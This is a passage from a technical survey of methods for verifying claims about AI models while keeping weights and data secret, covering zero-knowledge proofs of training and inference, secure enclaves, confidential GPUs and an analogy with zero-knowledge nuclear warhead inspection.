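*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adapted the idea to regulation. It defines a proof-of-training-data as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier that particular data produced a set of weights. A regulator could use one to learn how much data and computing power went into a model, or whether the developer had trained it on a particular harmful source. Shavit had also proposed a system for monitoring the chips that laboratories use for large training runs.

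Researchers wanted ways to check a training run that would work with how developers already train most large models. In one method, the developer commits in advance to the seed for the random numbers used in training. This prevents a dishonest developer from trying many seeds and keeping the most convenient one.

Another method uses the fact that a model temporarily overfits to data it has just trained on, so its loss on that data is unusually low. If a developer claims that a certain text was used just before a checkpoint, the verifier can compare the checkpoint's loss on that text with its loss on other texts, or with the loss at other checkpoints, without repeating any training steps. If there is no sign of recent training on the text, the claim is suspect.

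In experiments, these methods caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack from proof-of-learning research. The experiments tested only attacks that researchers had thought of, so they do not prove that no attack would work.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out two limits of proof-of-learning. First, the developer must know all the data before training begins, which rules out reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data as it learns. Second, the developer must show the verifier its training data, weights and code, so verification still conflicts with keeping them secret. The paper also lists as unsolved the related problem of verifying that a developer did not use a given dataset.

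### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training would remove this conflict. The developer commits to a dataset and to the finished weights, then proves that the declared training method produces those weights from that dataset, without revealing either to the verifier. The verifier also needs no tolerance, because the whole-number arithmetic inside the proof has only one correct result. But, as with inference, the proof applies only to a model that uses the same arithmetic.

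In 2023, Sanjam Garg and colleagues built the first practical protocols, for logistic regression. For a model with about 1,000 weights, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that the commitment takes an hour and the proof takes ten minutes and is 350 MB in size.

Proofs of training for deep networks soon followed. *zkDL* (2023) reports proving each training step in less than a second for an eight-layer network with 10 million weights and batches of 64 examples. Kaizen, the system Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues presented in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), needed 882 seconds per step for VGG-11, an image classifier of similar size. At those rates, proving a 78,000-step run would take less than a day with zkDL and more than two years with Kaizen.

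Differences in networks and hardware may explain some of the gap. Kaizen also uses incrementally verifiable computation, in which each new proof confirms both the latest step and the previous proof. The verifier therefore checks only the last proof, which is 1.6 MB and takes 0.13 seconds to check, however long the run was.

Two other systems from 2024 show how much proving time depends on what the developer has to prove. ZKAudit, by Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, took 328 seconds per training step for MobileNet v2. Confidential-DPproof, by Ali Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, proves that training followed a method that limits how much the model can reveal about any one person in the data. It took 100 hours for a model with 41,000 weights, and the verifier had to stay online throughout.

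*VeriLoRA* (2025) handles language models with billions of weights by proving only fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. It applies to LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set alongside them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, which contains nearly 17 million numbers, LoRA might add two narrow tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together contain about 65,000. The proof covers the whole fine-tuning process, including the gradients and the updates, and hides the weights and the data. But it does not cover the original model's training, which uses most of the data and computing power.

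All these systems follow the training step by step. Tan, Gascón and colleagues, in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, instead check how close the finished weights are to the best possible ones. This can take less computation, as the one-weight example shows. The gradient of the total loss on both training examples is 5w − 13, which is zero at the optimum of 2.6. At w = 2.58 the gradient is −0.1, and dividing its size by its slope of 5 gives the distance to the optimum, 0.02. A single gradient calculation is therefore enough, however many steps the developer took. This method only works when the loss has a single lowest point, which is not the case for deep networks.

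Despite its name, the system by Liang and colleagues proves how well a finished model performs, not how it was trained. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the loss on medical texts, and reveals the texts only after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer then proves the loss in zero knowledge. The computation required does not depend on the number of training steps.

For a model with 13 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, the estimated proving time is 131 seconds and the estimated checking time is under half a second. Committing to the weights would take about another half an hour, but the developer has to do this only once. These estimates come from adding up the times for separate operations, some measured on artificial data and others estimated from measurements at other sizes, rather than from timing a complete proof.

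| System | Largest model listed | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues (2023) | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | The whole training | 10 minutes |
| *zkDL* (2023) | Eight-layer network, 10 million weights | Each training step | Under 1 s per step |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) | VGG-11, 10.1 million weights | Each training step | 882 s per step |
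| ZKAudit (2024) | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million weights | Each training step | 328 s per step |
| Confidential-DPproof (2024) | Logistic regression, 41,000 weights | The whole training, with its privacy guarantee | 100 hours |
| *VeriLoRA* (2025) | Language models with billions of weights | Fine-tuning only | Not listed |
| Liang and colleagues (2026) | Language model, 13 billion weights | One test of the finished model | 131 s, estimated |

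Liang and colleagues call their system more efficient than earlier proofs of training because it handles a much larger model in less time, but they compare one run of a finished model with training steps, which also require gradients and updates. Their comparison also leaves out VeriLoRA. A regulator could use the system to confirm that a model had become better at medicine, or that its loss on texts about one group was no higher than on texts about another, but not to confirm which data the developer had used. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or provenance.

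## Garfinkel's report on cryptography and the example of nuclear warhead inspection

Garfinkel asked whether these systems could change politics, including agreements between states, while most of the researchers who built them had companies, customers and courts in mind. His *Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (May 2021) grew out of a workshop on blockchains that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, held in December 2016. He wrote most of it in 2017, as a newcomer to cryptography writing for other newcomers. Most of the report covers blockchains and cryptocurrencies, with about a page on checking agreements and a short appendix on AI.

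### Checking an agreement without intruding

Garfinkel starts from the conflict between verification and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman analysed, and finds that it also arises well outside arms control. Inspections under agreements on chemicals put companies' trade secrets at risk. The parties to the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme eventually accepted intrusive inspections, but the intrusion made the negotiations harder. Making inspections less intrusive can also make them less reliable.

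Garfinkel treats monitoring an agreement as a kind of surveillance and applies an argument he makes about police searches. An officer who searches a bag for a weapon sees everything else in it, while a dog trained to smell explosives reveals only whether there are any. Garfinkel thinks software could eventually work like the dog. If AI keeps improving, computers will take over more of the judgements that human analysts now make. If a computer can make a judgement, it can in principle make it on encrypted or secret-shared data, so whoever ordered the search learns only the result. This is an example of what he and others call structured transparency, in which information can be used for an agreed purpose and as little else as possible.

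Any task that a computer can do can in principle be done privately, because MPC can calculate any function of secret inputs. The claim that a computer will be able to do the task at all is a forecast. Garfinkel says that such tools would need "extremely significant advancements" in AI as well as in the efficiency of private computation. He worries especially about rare offences, such as terrorism. Suppose a program watches video from a nuclear plant, catches 99 per cent of the hours that contain a violation and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If one hour in 10,000 contains a violation, the program raises about a hundred false alarms for each real one, and someone would still have to look at the footage.

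The most noteworthy trial Garfinkel found was a system in Estonia that used MPC to compare companies' declared sales and purchases, so that the tax office could detect fraud without reading their accounts. Estonia did not adopt it.

Zero-knowledge proofs have a more direct use when the agreement is about algorithms. If states agreed on which programs may control autonomous weapons or count votes, each could prove that it ran only approved ones, as in the scheme of Kroll and colleagues. But Garfinkel warns that a zero-knowledge proof cannot prove more than an ordinary one can. Showing that a banned material exists nowhere in a country is very hard by any means, and zero-knowledge proofs do not make it easier. A laboratory that had to show it had trained no other models would face the same difficulty.

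### What changed after 2017

Garfinkel (2017), in *Recent Developments in Cryptography and Potential Long-Term Consequences*, made the same argument using homomorphic encryption instead of MPC, which this first version left out for lack of space. Its example was a set of cameras in a nuclear facility, connected to an encrypted program that could detect misuse of the plant or tampering with the cameras. The program would send its encrypted result to the inspectors, who would decrypt it without seeing any footage. Garfinkel called this "very far from feasible".

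Another obstacle was that the plant's operator, like the health service that never analysed its customers' DNA, could cheat unnoticed. For example, the operator could run the program on a recording of an uneventful day. The inspectors would then decrypt an accurate result for that recording instead of the footage they wanted checked.

By 2021 the cameras had gone and MPC had become the main tool. Garfinkel describes his revisions as modest, and his overall judgement is indeed the same in both versions, but on verification the change is substantial:

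| Topic | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Main tool for private monitoring | Homomorphic encryption | MPC |
| Simplest use of zero-knowledge proofs in agreements | Property recorded on a blockchain | Showing that only approved algorithms are in use |
| Inefficiency of homomorphic encryption | Rules out broad private surveillance for now | May hardly matter, because MPC can do most of the same work |
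| Smart contracts (agreements that a program carries out automatically) for enforcing AI treaties | Possible, but not necessarily plausible | Possible, but probably not very likely |

### What he wrote about AI

The appendix lists seven ways progress in AI and in cryptography might affect each other. The sixth concerns governance. If AI leads to autonomous weapons, more damaging cyberweapons or serious accidents, states may need international agreements on how to develop and use it. Garfinkel writes that zero-knowledge proofs or private computation might then make it easier to verify compliance without sharing too much sensitive information. He covers this idea in one sentence and refers readers back to his page on agreements, but does not say what a laboratory would have to prove, or to whom.

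The seventh is an idea from Andrew Trask, a machine learning researcher. A developer could use fully homomorphic encryption to train an AI system on encrypted data or in an encrypted virtual world. The system could then read only encrypted inputs and produce only encrypted outputs. A stolen copy would be useless without the key, and the developer could keep testing the system in the encrypted world before decrypting it for use in the real one. Garfinkel presented this in 2017 mainly as a way to prevent accidents, but in 2021 he emphasised theft and premature use. A developer who wanted to skip the tests could still do so, since the developer holds the key.

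### How to check a warhead without learning its design

Garfinkel's best evidence that two rivals could verify something secret came from nuclear physics. Existing agreements between the United States and Russia limit deployed strategic weapons, and inspectors can check compliance by counting silos, submarines and bombers. A treaty that also covered stored warheads, or warheads awaiting dismantlement, would require inspectors to examine individual warheads. Otherwise a state could hand over dummies for destruction and keep the real ones. But warhead designs are among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

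*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) describes two older approaches. In the first, inspectors check agreed attributes, such as whether an object contains at least a certain mass of plutonium. But the host, the state under inspection, knows the thresholds and therefore how much it can remove unnoticed. In the second, inspectors compare the object with a template, a warhead they already accept as genuine. Both approaches usually involve measuring something secret, so engineers surround the instrument with an information barrier, which analyses the data and shows only a green or red light. The host has to be sure that the barrier leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure that nobody has tampered with it to show a false result. It is harder to satisfy them both when the device is more complicated.

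Alexander Glaser, a physicist at Princeton, mentioned over lunch that he wanted to verify warheads without learning anything about them. David Dobkin, a computer scientist, told him that computer scientists called this a zero-knowledge proof. Glaser then worked with Boaz Barak, a cryptographer, and Robert Goldston, a fusion physicist, on a measurement that would never record the secret.

Their 2012 design, the random version, sends a beam of neutrons through the object to an array of detectors. Dense parts let fewer neutrons through, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host starts each detector at a secret random number from 0 to 7, and the detector keeps only three binary digits from the middle of its count. The lower digits are mostly noise, and the higher ones could reveal the design. For a count of 137,531, the middle digits stand for 4. A detector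 that started at 5 would end at 1, because 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. The inspector learns nothing from the 1 because the starting number was random.

The host loads two arrays with the same random numbers and uses one on the template and the other on the object. When the inspector subtracts one result from the other, the random numbers cancel and only the differences between the template and the object remain. In computer simulations, the comparison revealed the removal of 800 grams of plutonium and the replacement of the plutonium with lead or plutonium dioxide. To check that the host loaded the arrays identically, the inspector can ask for ten pairs, examine nine and use the tenth. A host that tampered with one pair would have a one in ten chance of avoiding detection.

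**The complement version.** This design relied on hypothetical detectors that had to discard part of their own count. Glaser, Barak and Goldston later switched to bubble detectors, in which a neutron turns a drop of superheated liquid into a bubble. These have no electronics to spy on, but they can only add to their count, so the protocol they published in *Nature* in 2014 needs only addition.

Let N_max be the number of bubbles that a detector would show after exposure to the beam with nothing in the way, and R the number it would show behind the reference warhead. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads the detector with the complement, N_max − R bubbles. If the object under inspection lets through T neutrons that make bubbles, the final count is

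(N_max − R) + T.

For a genuine warhead, T equals R and the count is N_max, so every detector in the array shows the same number, as if no object had been in the beam. In simulations that Glaser and Goldston (2015) presented, N_max was 5,000. If R is 1,000 for one detector, the host preloads 4,000 bubbles, and a genuine warhead brings the total to 5,000. If someone has removed plutonium and 1,300 neutrons get through, the total is 5,300.

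Neutron counts vary at random by about the square root of the expected number. If the host preloaded exactly 4,000 bubbles every time, repeated readings would vary by about √1,000 ≈ 32, and the inspector could work out the secret R from that variation. The preload therefore has to vary too, as it does if the host also makes it with neutrons. The two variances then add up to 4,000 + 1,000 = 5,000, so the readings vary by about 71 whatever the value of R. An excess of 300 is more than four times that variation.

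A dishonest host could still prepare an array to suit a fake. For the fake that lets through 1,300 neutrons, a preload of 3,700 would give the expected total of 5,000. The inspector therefore measures both the reference warhead and the object, and randomly chooses which array to use on each. If the doctored array is used on the reference warhead, it shows 4,700, while the unaltered array shows 5,300 on the fake. If the host doctors both arrays, the reference warhead always gives the wrong total. A fake has a 1 in 2 chance of passing one round and a 1 in 32 chance of passing five. Glaser and Goldston put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

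The secrecy holds only if the host follows the protocol. When a fake warhead fails inspection, the differences between the counts can reveal something about the real design, which gives the host another reason not to cheat. An honest host also has reason to worry about mistakes, since loading an array wrongly could expose the same information.

The 2014 evidence came from calculations, but *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reported a laboratory test that used bubble detectors, with arrangements of blocks in place of warheads. According to Physics World, an arrangement that matches the reference produces the same pattern as an empty beam, and any other arrangement produces a different one. The team confirmed that this works with real neutrons. Sébastien Philippe, one of the researchers, called the experiment the first experimental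 demonstration of a physical zero-knowledge proof.

In the same year, *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, 2016) described a second method, which Kemp developed with colleagues. It maps both the shape of an object and its isotopes, and protects the result with a physical version of a cryptographic hash that uses no electronics or software.

Garfinkel writes that the 2014 paper showed that physical zero-knowledge proofs can verify the disposal of a genuine warhead. This somewhat overstates the result, because nobody had yet tried the method on a real warhead. After the experiment, Princeton University (2016) listed several open questions, including how to prepare the detectors to both sides' satisfaction, whether it is safe to fire neutrons at actual warheads, and how to obtain and confirm the warhead used for comparison.

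### Where a model differs from a warhead

Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) calls the reference warhead a "golden warhead". If it is a fake, every similar fake will pass inspection. To avoid this, an inspector might take the reference warhead from a deployed missile, assuming that no state arms its missiles with dummies.

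The comparison itself is easier with an AI model than with a warhead. The hash that a regulator records when it approves a model can serve as the template. The inspector does not have to allow for noise or guard a secret object between visits.

But an AI inspector often has no template. A state builds many warheads to the same design, while a laboratory's new model is usually one of a kind, and nobody has a certified safe model to compare it with. The inspector must then rely on attributes, such as a test score or the amount of computing power used in training. These have the same weakness as a minimum mass of plutonium. If a treaty limits the computing power for each training run, a laboratory can stop just below the limit or look for ways to improve the model that the limit does not count.

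AI models are easy to copy, which is a bigger problem. When a state dismantles a warhead in front of inspectors, it has one fewer, and replacing it requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which is hard to make and which inspectors can try to track. But a laboratory that deletes a model in front of inspectors may still have a copy elsewhere. An agreement to limit AI would therefore have to count something scarcer than files, such as the specialised chips used for training.

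The neutron test also relies on a link between the size of a change and its importance. Removing 800 grams of plutonium changes the counts a great deal, whereas small manufacturing differences hardly affect them, so the inspector can set a sensible tolerance. Neural networks have no such simple link. A developer may be able to add a hidden harmful behaviour by changing a small fraction of a model's weights, and may also change every weight slightly without much effect on its behaviour. An inspector who relies on a hash must require an exact match, so the regulator must examine the model again after every update.

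Finally, the warhead test avoids the extra computation that makes private computation so difficult. The beam and the bubbles do the addition physically, so hiding the design takes no more work than revealing it. A laboratory that wants to hide its weights, however, needs extra computation for every multiplication. The experiment is good evidence that rivals can verify a secret object in principle, but it doesn't show whether doing the same for a neural network would be practical.

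### Why Garfinkel did not expect much soon

In 2021, Garfinkel estimated very roughly that computing on fully homomorphically encrypted data was a billion times less efficient than computing on ordinary data. At that rate, a one-second calculation would take about 32 years. He concluded that fully homomorphic encryption was useful only for extremely simple calculations. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) was far more efficient, but it still made training a deep learning system about a thousand times slower, so a month of training would take 83 years.

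Garfinkel noted that available computing power and bandwidth had grown about a hundredfold per decade. If that continued, hardware alone would make up for a thousandfold overhead from private computation in 15 years and a billionfold one in 45. People could then do privately what they can do openly today, but developers would meanwhile use the better hardware to train larger models. Private computation would therefore stay 15 or 45 years behind unless its methods improved.

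These techniques have improved, especially homomorphic encryption, and a billionfold overhead now looks much too high beside the estimate by Das and colleagues for private language models. In 2017, Garfinkel saw no solid theoretical reason why homomorphic encryption could not become much more efficient, but he thought the overhead of MPC might never become negligible. Users would then have to want privacy enough to accept the overhead. A company may not if its customers are content to hand over their data, but two states that distrust each other might, because they may be unable to reach an agreement without private verification.

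Both versions conclude that it was premature to predict that any of these technologies would matter as much as earlier advances in cryptography, though Garfinkel thought the field was well worth following. He also pointed out that decades can pass between the invention of a technology and its widespread use. Cryptographers developed public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key, in the 1970s, but WhatsApp did not turn on end-to-end encryption for all its users until 2016.

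## The 2020 report on verifiable claims and its turn to secure hardware

Garfinkel judged private computation too inefficient to have much effect soon. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) looked for steps that AI developers could take immediately to let outsiders check their claims about their systems. Besides cryptography, they proposed secure chips, which can hide a model with far less extra computation than cryptographic methods need.

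The report has 59 authors from 30 institutions, including OpenAI, Google, Intel and the universities of Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford. It grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, which Kroll, Garfinkel and Trask attended. Specialists drafted the parts on their own subjects, and authorship does not imply agreement with the whole report.

### What makes a claim verifiable

Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can use evidence and arguments to assess how likely it is to be true. This is a lower standard than mathematical proof. A developer's promise to act in society's interests is too vague to check, but a statement that the developer follows published rules for handling data can be true or false.

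Brundage and colleagues base their approach on the assurance cases that engineers write for nuclear power stations and aircraft. An engineer divides a broad claim, such as that a power station is safe, into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. In an assurance case for a bank's lending model, a zero-knowledge proof could support the claim that the bank used the approved weights, but the bank would need other evidence that the model was fair. Brundage and colleagues point out that narrow claims are easier to verify than the general ones people care about most.

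They recommend ten mechanisms, two of which concern ways of hiding a model or its data while using them:

| Type | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party audits; red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave); rewards for finding flaws; sharing reports of incidents |
| Software | Audit trails; research on how models reach their outputs; **privacy-preserving machine learning** |
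| Hardware | **Secure hardware for machine learning**; precise measurement of computing power; computing power for academic researchers |

OpenAI, where several of the lead authors worked, announced that it would look to adopt several of these mechanisms, without saying which.

### Encrypted computation

Privacy-preserving machine learning includes two methods that mainly protect people's data. In federated learning, phones or hospitals train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central server. Differential privacy adds random noise so that a model reveals little about any one person. Neither method prevents theft of the model, but encrypted computation can, because the model stays encrypted while it runs.

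Brundage and colleagues write that developers could therefore share sensitive models with auditors more securely, but they give this idea one sentence and do not describe a procedure. With homomorphic encryption, an auditor could run her questions through encrypted weights, but the answers would also be encrypted. She would have to rely on the developer, who holds the key, to decrypt them honestly. Functional encryption, which Brundage and colleagues also list, lets the developer issue a key that reveals only the result of one agreed calculation, such as a test score.

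Encrypted computation requires extra computing and communication. In 2020 there were also no common standards for comparing new methods, and a typical AI developer did not know enough cryptography to use these methods. Most developers who did use them worked at large technology companies with their own specialists.

Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that developers build, share and use open-source tools for privacy-preserving machine learning, and measure their performance against common standards. They name projects to support, including OpenMined and Microsoft SEAL. Good tools would spare developers from learning cryptography, and shared benchmarks would help outsiders check claims about a method's performance. But developers might also tune their systems to the benchmarks and neglect the systems' intended purpose.

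The tool CrypTen was available by 2021, but in 2026 Das and colleagues still found hardly any directly comparable results for private language models.

### How an enclave supports a claim about a model

A secure enclave keeps a program and its data out of reach of the machine's owner, and remote attestation tells a distant party which program is inside. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a cloud customer who wants to know that the provider has not substituted a weaker model. They do not set out a protocol, but one for the bank that must use an approved loan model could work as follows:

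1. The regulator records a hash of the approved weights and a hash of a public program that runs them.
2. The bank starts the program in an enclave on its own machine. The program creates a private key for signing answers and a public key for checking the signatures.
3. The chip signs a statement that contains the hash of the program and the public key.
4. The bank loads its weights. The program hashes them, runs the model on each application, and signs the application, the answer and the hash together.

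The inspector checks the signatures and compares the hashes with the regulator's. She never sees the weights, and the bank only has to run the model, not compute a proof. But she has to trust the chip's maker, because the mathematics does not prevent a faulty chip from signing a false statement.

According to Brundage and colleagues, one especially promising possibility is a guarantee that a model will never leave a particular chip. A laboratory can delete a model in front of inspectors and still keep a copy. The guarantee would help with this problem, provided that no copy existed before the model entered the chip.

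The report also describes Project Oak, a Google project that attaches a policy to each set of data. An enclave may pass the data to a second enclave only after attestation shows that the second runs software that enforces the policy. Anyone can inspect Oak's code, but how well it protects data depends on the policy. For example, Oak would enforce a policy that allowed a company to publish its customers' records.

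### Why AI chips had no enclaves

By 2020 enclaves were common in ordinary processors, but developers were moving their largest models to chips designed for AI, such as Google's TPUs. A chip maker would have to pay for new security features with every design, and the cost per chip would be high if each design sold in small numbers and was soon replaced. Many makers of AI chips were also smaller than Intel or Nvidia, and their chips were laid out so differently that an enclave might not suit them.

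Brundage and colleagues count graphics processors as ordinary hardware and cite a 2018 research design for enclaves on them, but add that researchers still had to make such enclaves more practical. They recommend that companies and universities work together on security features for AI chips, or agree on how to use existing secure hardware for machine learning.

To show the cost of training in an enclave, they cite figures for ResNet-32, an image classifier. These come from Hynes, Cheng and Song (2018), in *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data*. Their system, Myelin, lets several owners of private data, such as hospitals, train a model together in an Intel enclave. Each owner releases data only after the enclave has attested to its program. The first two rows below are the figures that Brundage and colleagues give:

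| Training of ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 | Minutes per epoch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | 12.3 | 92.4% |
| Myelin | 12.9 | 90.8% |
| Myelin without differential privacy | 11.4 | 92.4% |

In the first two rows, training in an enclave is 5 per cent slower and 1.6 points less accurate than training outside it, but Myelin also adds noise for differential privacy, which Brundage and colleagues do not mention. The noise seems to have caused the loss of accuracy, because without it, accuracy in the enclave matched that of the ordinary run. The enclave run without noise was also faster than training outside the enclave, which suggests that differences in software affected the times as well.

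Myelin also guards against indirect leaks, in which an outsider might infer the data by timing a calculation or watching which parts of memory it uses. Hynes and colleagues therefore replaced operations whose memory use depended on the data. They also kept the part of Myelin that handles the enclave to about 1,500 lines of code, so that people could realistically check it. This matters for attestation because a program's hash is useful only to people who know what the program does.

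The small slowdown is a poor guide to how much enclaves would have slowed a large laboratory. Both runs used an ordinary processor. Laboratories trained large models on much faster chips, which developers could not use with an enclave in 2018.

### Slalom

In *Slalom*, Tramèr and Boneh (2018) showed that an unprotected graphics processor ran neural network inference at least 50 times as fast as an Intel enclave. The enclave had at most 128 MB of protected memory, and the image classifier VGG16 needs about 550 MB. The enclave was still roughly 100 to 1,000 times as fast as cryptographic methods.

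Slalom lets an enclave offload matrix multiplication to a faster, untrusted graphics processor. The enclave checks the results with Freivalds' test, a quick method that preceded SafetyNets. It calculates ReLU and other nonlinear functions itself, which takes only about 1.5 per cent of the computation in VGG16.

Because the weights do not change during inference, the enclave can do part of the check in advance. Suppose a layer's weights form a matrix W with rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The enclave picks a secret random vector s = (1, 3) and calculates

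Ws = (2, 7).

For the input x = (1, 2), the graphics processor should return y = xW = (4, 4). The enclave then checks that

y·s = 4·1 + 4·3 = 16 and x·(Ws) = 1·2 + 2·7 = 16.

If the graphics processor returned (4, 5), the first sum would be 19 and the check would fail. The enclave can reuse s for later inputs because it keeps s secret from the graphics processor. It also stores only the short vectors s and Ws instead of the weights, which reduces the memory that VGG16 requires to 36 MB.

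The enclave can hide the customer's input in a similar way. Before the input arrives, the enclave picks a random vector r = (5, 1) and calculates rW = (11, 2). It sends x + r = (6, 3) to the graphics processor, which returns (15, 6). Subtracting (11, 2) gives the correct result, (4, 4). Slalom works modulo a prime and uses each r only once, so x + r reveals nothing about x to the graphics processor.

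In tests, Slalom ran networks 6 to 20 times faster than the enclave alone, or 4 to 11 times faster when it also hid the inputs. For a 50-layer network, a false result had less than a one in 22 billion chance of passing.

Slalom exposes the weights to the graphics processor, so a laboratory that rented the chip from a company it did not trust could not use Slalom to protect its model. In an inspection, the laboratory would own the graphics processor and would only need to hide the weights from the inspector. Slalom can hide them if the laboratory first commits to the model.

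Tramèr and Boneh left training as an open problem. The weights change after every batch, so the enclave would have to recalculate Ws each time. The rounding that works for inference is also too coarse for training, where the weights vary more in size.

### Can a verifier trust an enclave?

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have broken enclaves. One attack they cite, Foreshadow, extracted keys from Intel's enclaves in 2018. If a bank obtained its chip's signing key, it could falsely attest that the approved program was running.

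They reply that enclaves still help defenders concentrate their efforts and that an attacker has to resort to relatively extreme measures. Tramèr and Boneh expected Intel to make its enclaves secure enough eventually, and noted that other designs were available. However, researchers have kept finding attacks. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, cite several published between 2021 and 2025. They point out that attestation at least identifies the software version, so a verifier can stop accepting a version with a known flaw.

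The reply works well for a hospital that worries about thieves, since extreme measures deter most thieves. It is weaker for a treaty, where the possible attacker is a state that owns the machines and can spend years taking chips apart. With one stolen signing key, an attacker could sign any number of false statements.

In *Part III* of a series on security hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that commercial designs will often not be secure enough for such uses. Chipmakers plan for less determined attackers and hurry to release new chips, and buyers can rarely judge how secure a chip is. A rival state might also suspect a deliberate weakness, and Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards.

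Open-source designs, which Brundage and colleagues also welcomed, would let everyone examine the chip's plans. For states that remain suspicious, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each machine, one from each rival bloc, and having the machine lock if their outputs differ. Both sides would still have to trust the casing that protects the mechanism comparing the outputs.

### The appendix on arms control

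In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues consider agreements between states, mainly on lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack people without a human decision. No outside authority can force states to comply, so they usually rely on the threat of responding in kind. An agreement is more likely to succeed if:

- it draws a clear line between permitted and banned weapons;
- the horror of the weapon outweighs its military value;
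- states can confirm that others are complying;
- only a few states have to take part.

AI is difficult in several of these ways because it is widely available, it has many civilian uses, and people disagree about which military uses are acceptable.

Brundage and colleagues call hardware "uniquely governable, at least in principle". A chip can perform only a known number of operations per second, and its maker needs physical materials that inspectors can count and track. Data, code and models, by contrast, are very easy to copy. States might therefore apply existing tools, such as export controls and on-site inspections, to chips.

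They call this discussion exploratory, warn of "major practical challenges", and write that it is unclear what hardware-based verification would look like. Their only example is a bottleneck in the manufacture of autonomous weapons.

The appendix does not mention cryptographic proofs or enclaves, and the inspectors it describes would count chips rather than read attestations from them. It also does not discuss the conflict between verification and secrecy, although the report cites Coe and Vaynman elsewhere.

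Counting chips could help verify that a laboratory has trained no other models, which the cryptographic methods cannot establish. Measuring computing power, as the report recommends, would also help. An auditor who knew that a laboratory had far more computing power than its declared project used could ask what the rest was for. But a chip count would not show what any chip had calculated, and attestation can help with that. Later proposals for treaties on computing power try to combine chip counts with attestation.

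### Confidential computing on Nvidia's chips

In 2022 Nvidia announced the H100, a graphics processor for AI with an enclave mode called confidential computing. According to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), the chip works as an enclave only in a machine that also has an ordinary processor with its own enclave, from AMD or Intel. The H100 checks its software at start-up and can attest to its own state. Existing programs for Nvidia's chips run without changes.

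*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes two gaps in the H100's protection and reports that its successor, the B100, closes both:

| Part of the system | H100 | B100 |
|---|---|---|
| Link between ordinary and graphics processor | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Graphics processor's main memory | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| Direct links between graphics processors | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

The missing encryption between chips matters for large models. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, enough for at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each, so a laboratory must divide a larger model among several chips. To keep the messages between those chips secret, the laboratory must send them through the ordinary processor instead of the direct links.

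In September 2025, customers could rent H100s in this mode from Microsoft and Google, but no cloud company offered B100s in it. By August 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) had tested several linked chips of the B100's generation. The tested system protects weights, questions and answers in memory and on all the links. A verifier receives one attestation from the Intel processor and another from the Nvidia chip, so she has to trust both companies.

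Independent researchers had only recently begun to examine these systems closely. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains how Nvidia's design works internally so that later security research can build on it.

Security depends on the owner's settings as well as the chip's design. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured the speed of a rented machine that had Secure Boot switched off. Secure Boot checks the software that starts the machine, so the paper does not claim that the configuration was fully secure. An inspector would have to confirm that the attestation covered every setting she relied on.

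### Attested tests of a hidden model

Schnabl and colleagues used enclaves to build the kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues had hoped encrypted computation would allow. The laboratory sends its encrypted weights to an enclave, and the auditor sends an encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and records the score in a public log, with an attestation containing hashes of the model and the test.

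A second enclave later serves the model to customers. It hashes the weights and stops if the hash does not match the log. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the tested model. A private test under multiparty computation does not show which model customers use.

The prototype ran on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics processors. Schnabl and colleagues compressed Llama-3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, to four bits per weight so that it would fit into memory. The compressed model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions was 51.4 per cent, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model.

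The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, while an unprotected graphics processor produced 202. Generating a hundred thousand tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on the graphics processor. The paper's introduction gives this ratio as 21.7, but its table of results lists 21.7 as the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect that an enclave on a graphics processor could reduce the overhead to a factor of about five.

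A verifier who does not trust Amazon could ask the laboratory to repeat the audit on enclaves from other makers, then rely on whichever attestation she trusted. But the laboratory would have to load its weights into every enclave, and an attacker who broke any of them could steal the model.

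## Structured transparency: a framework for controlled information flows

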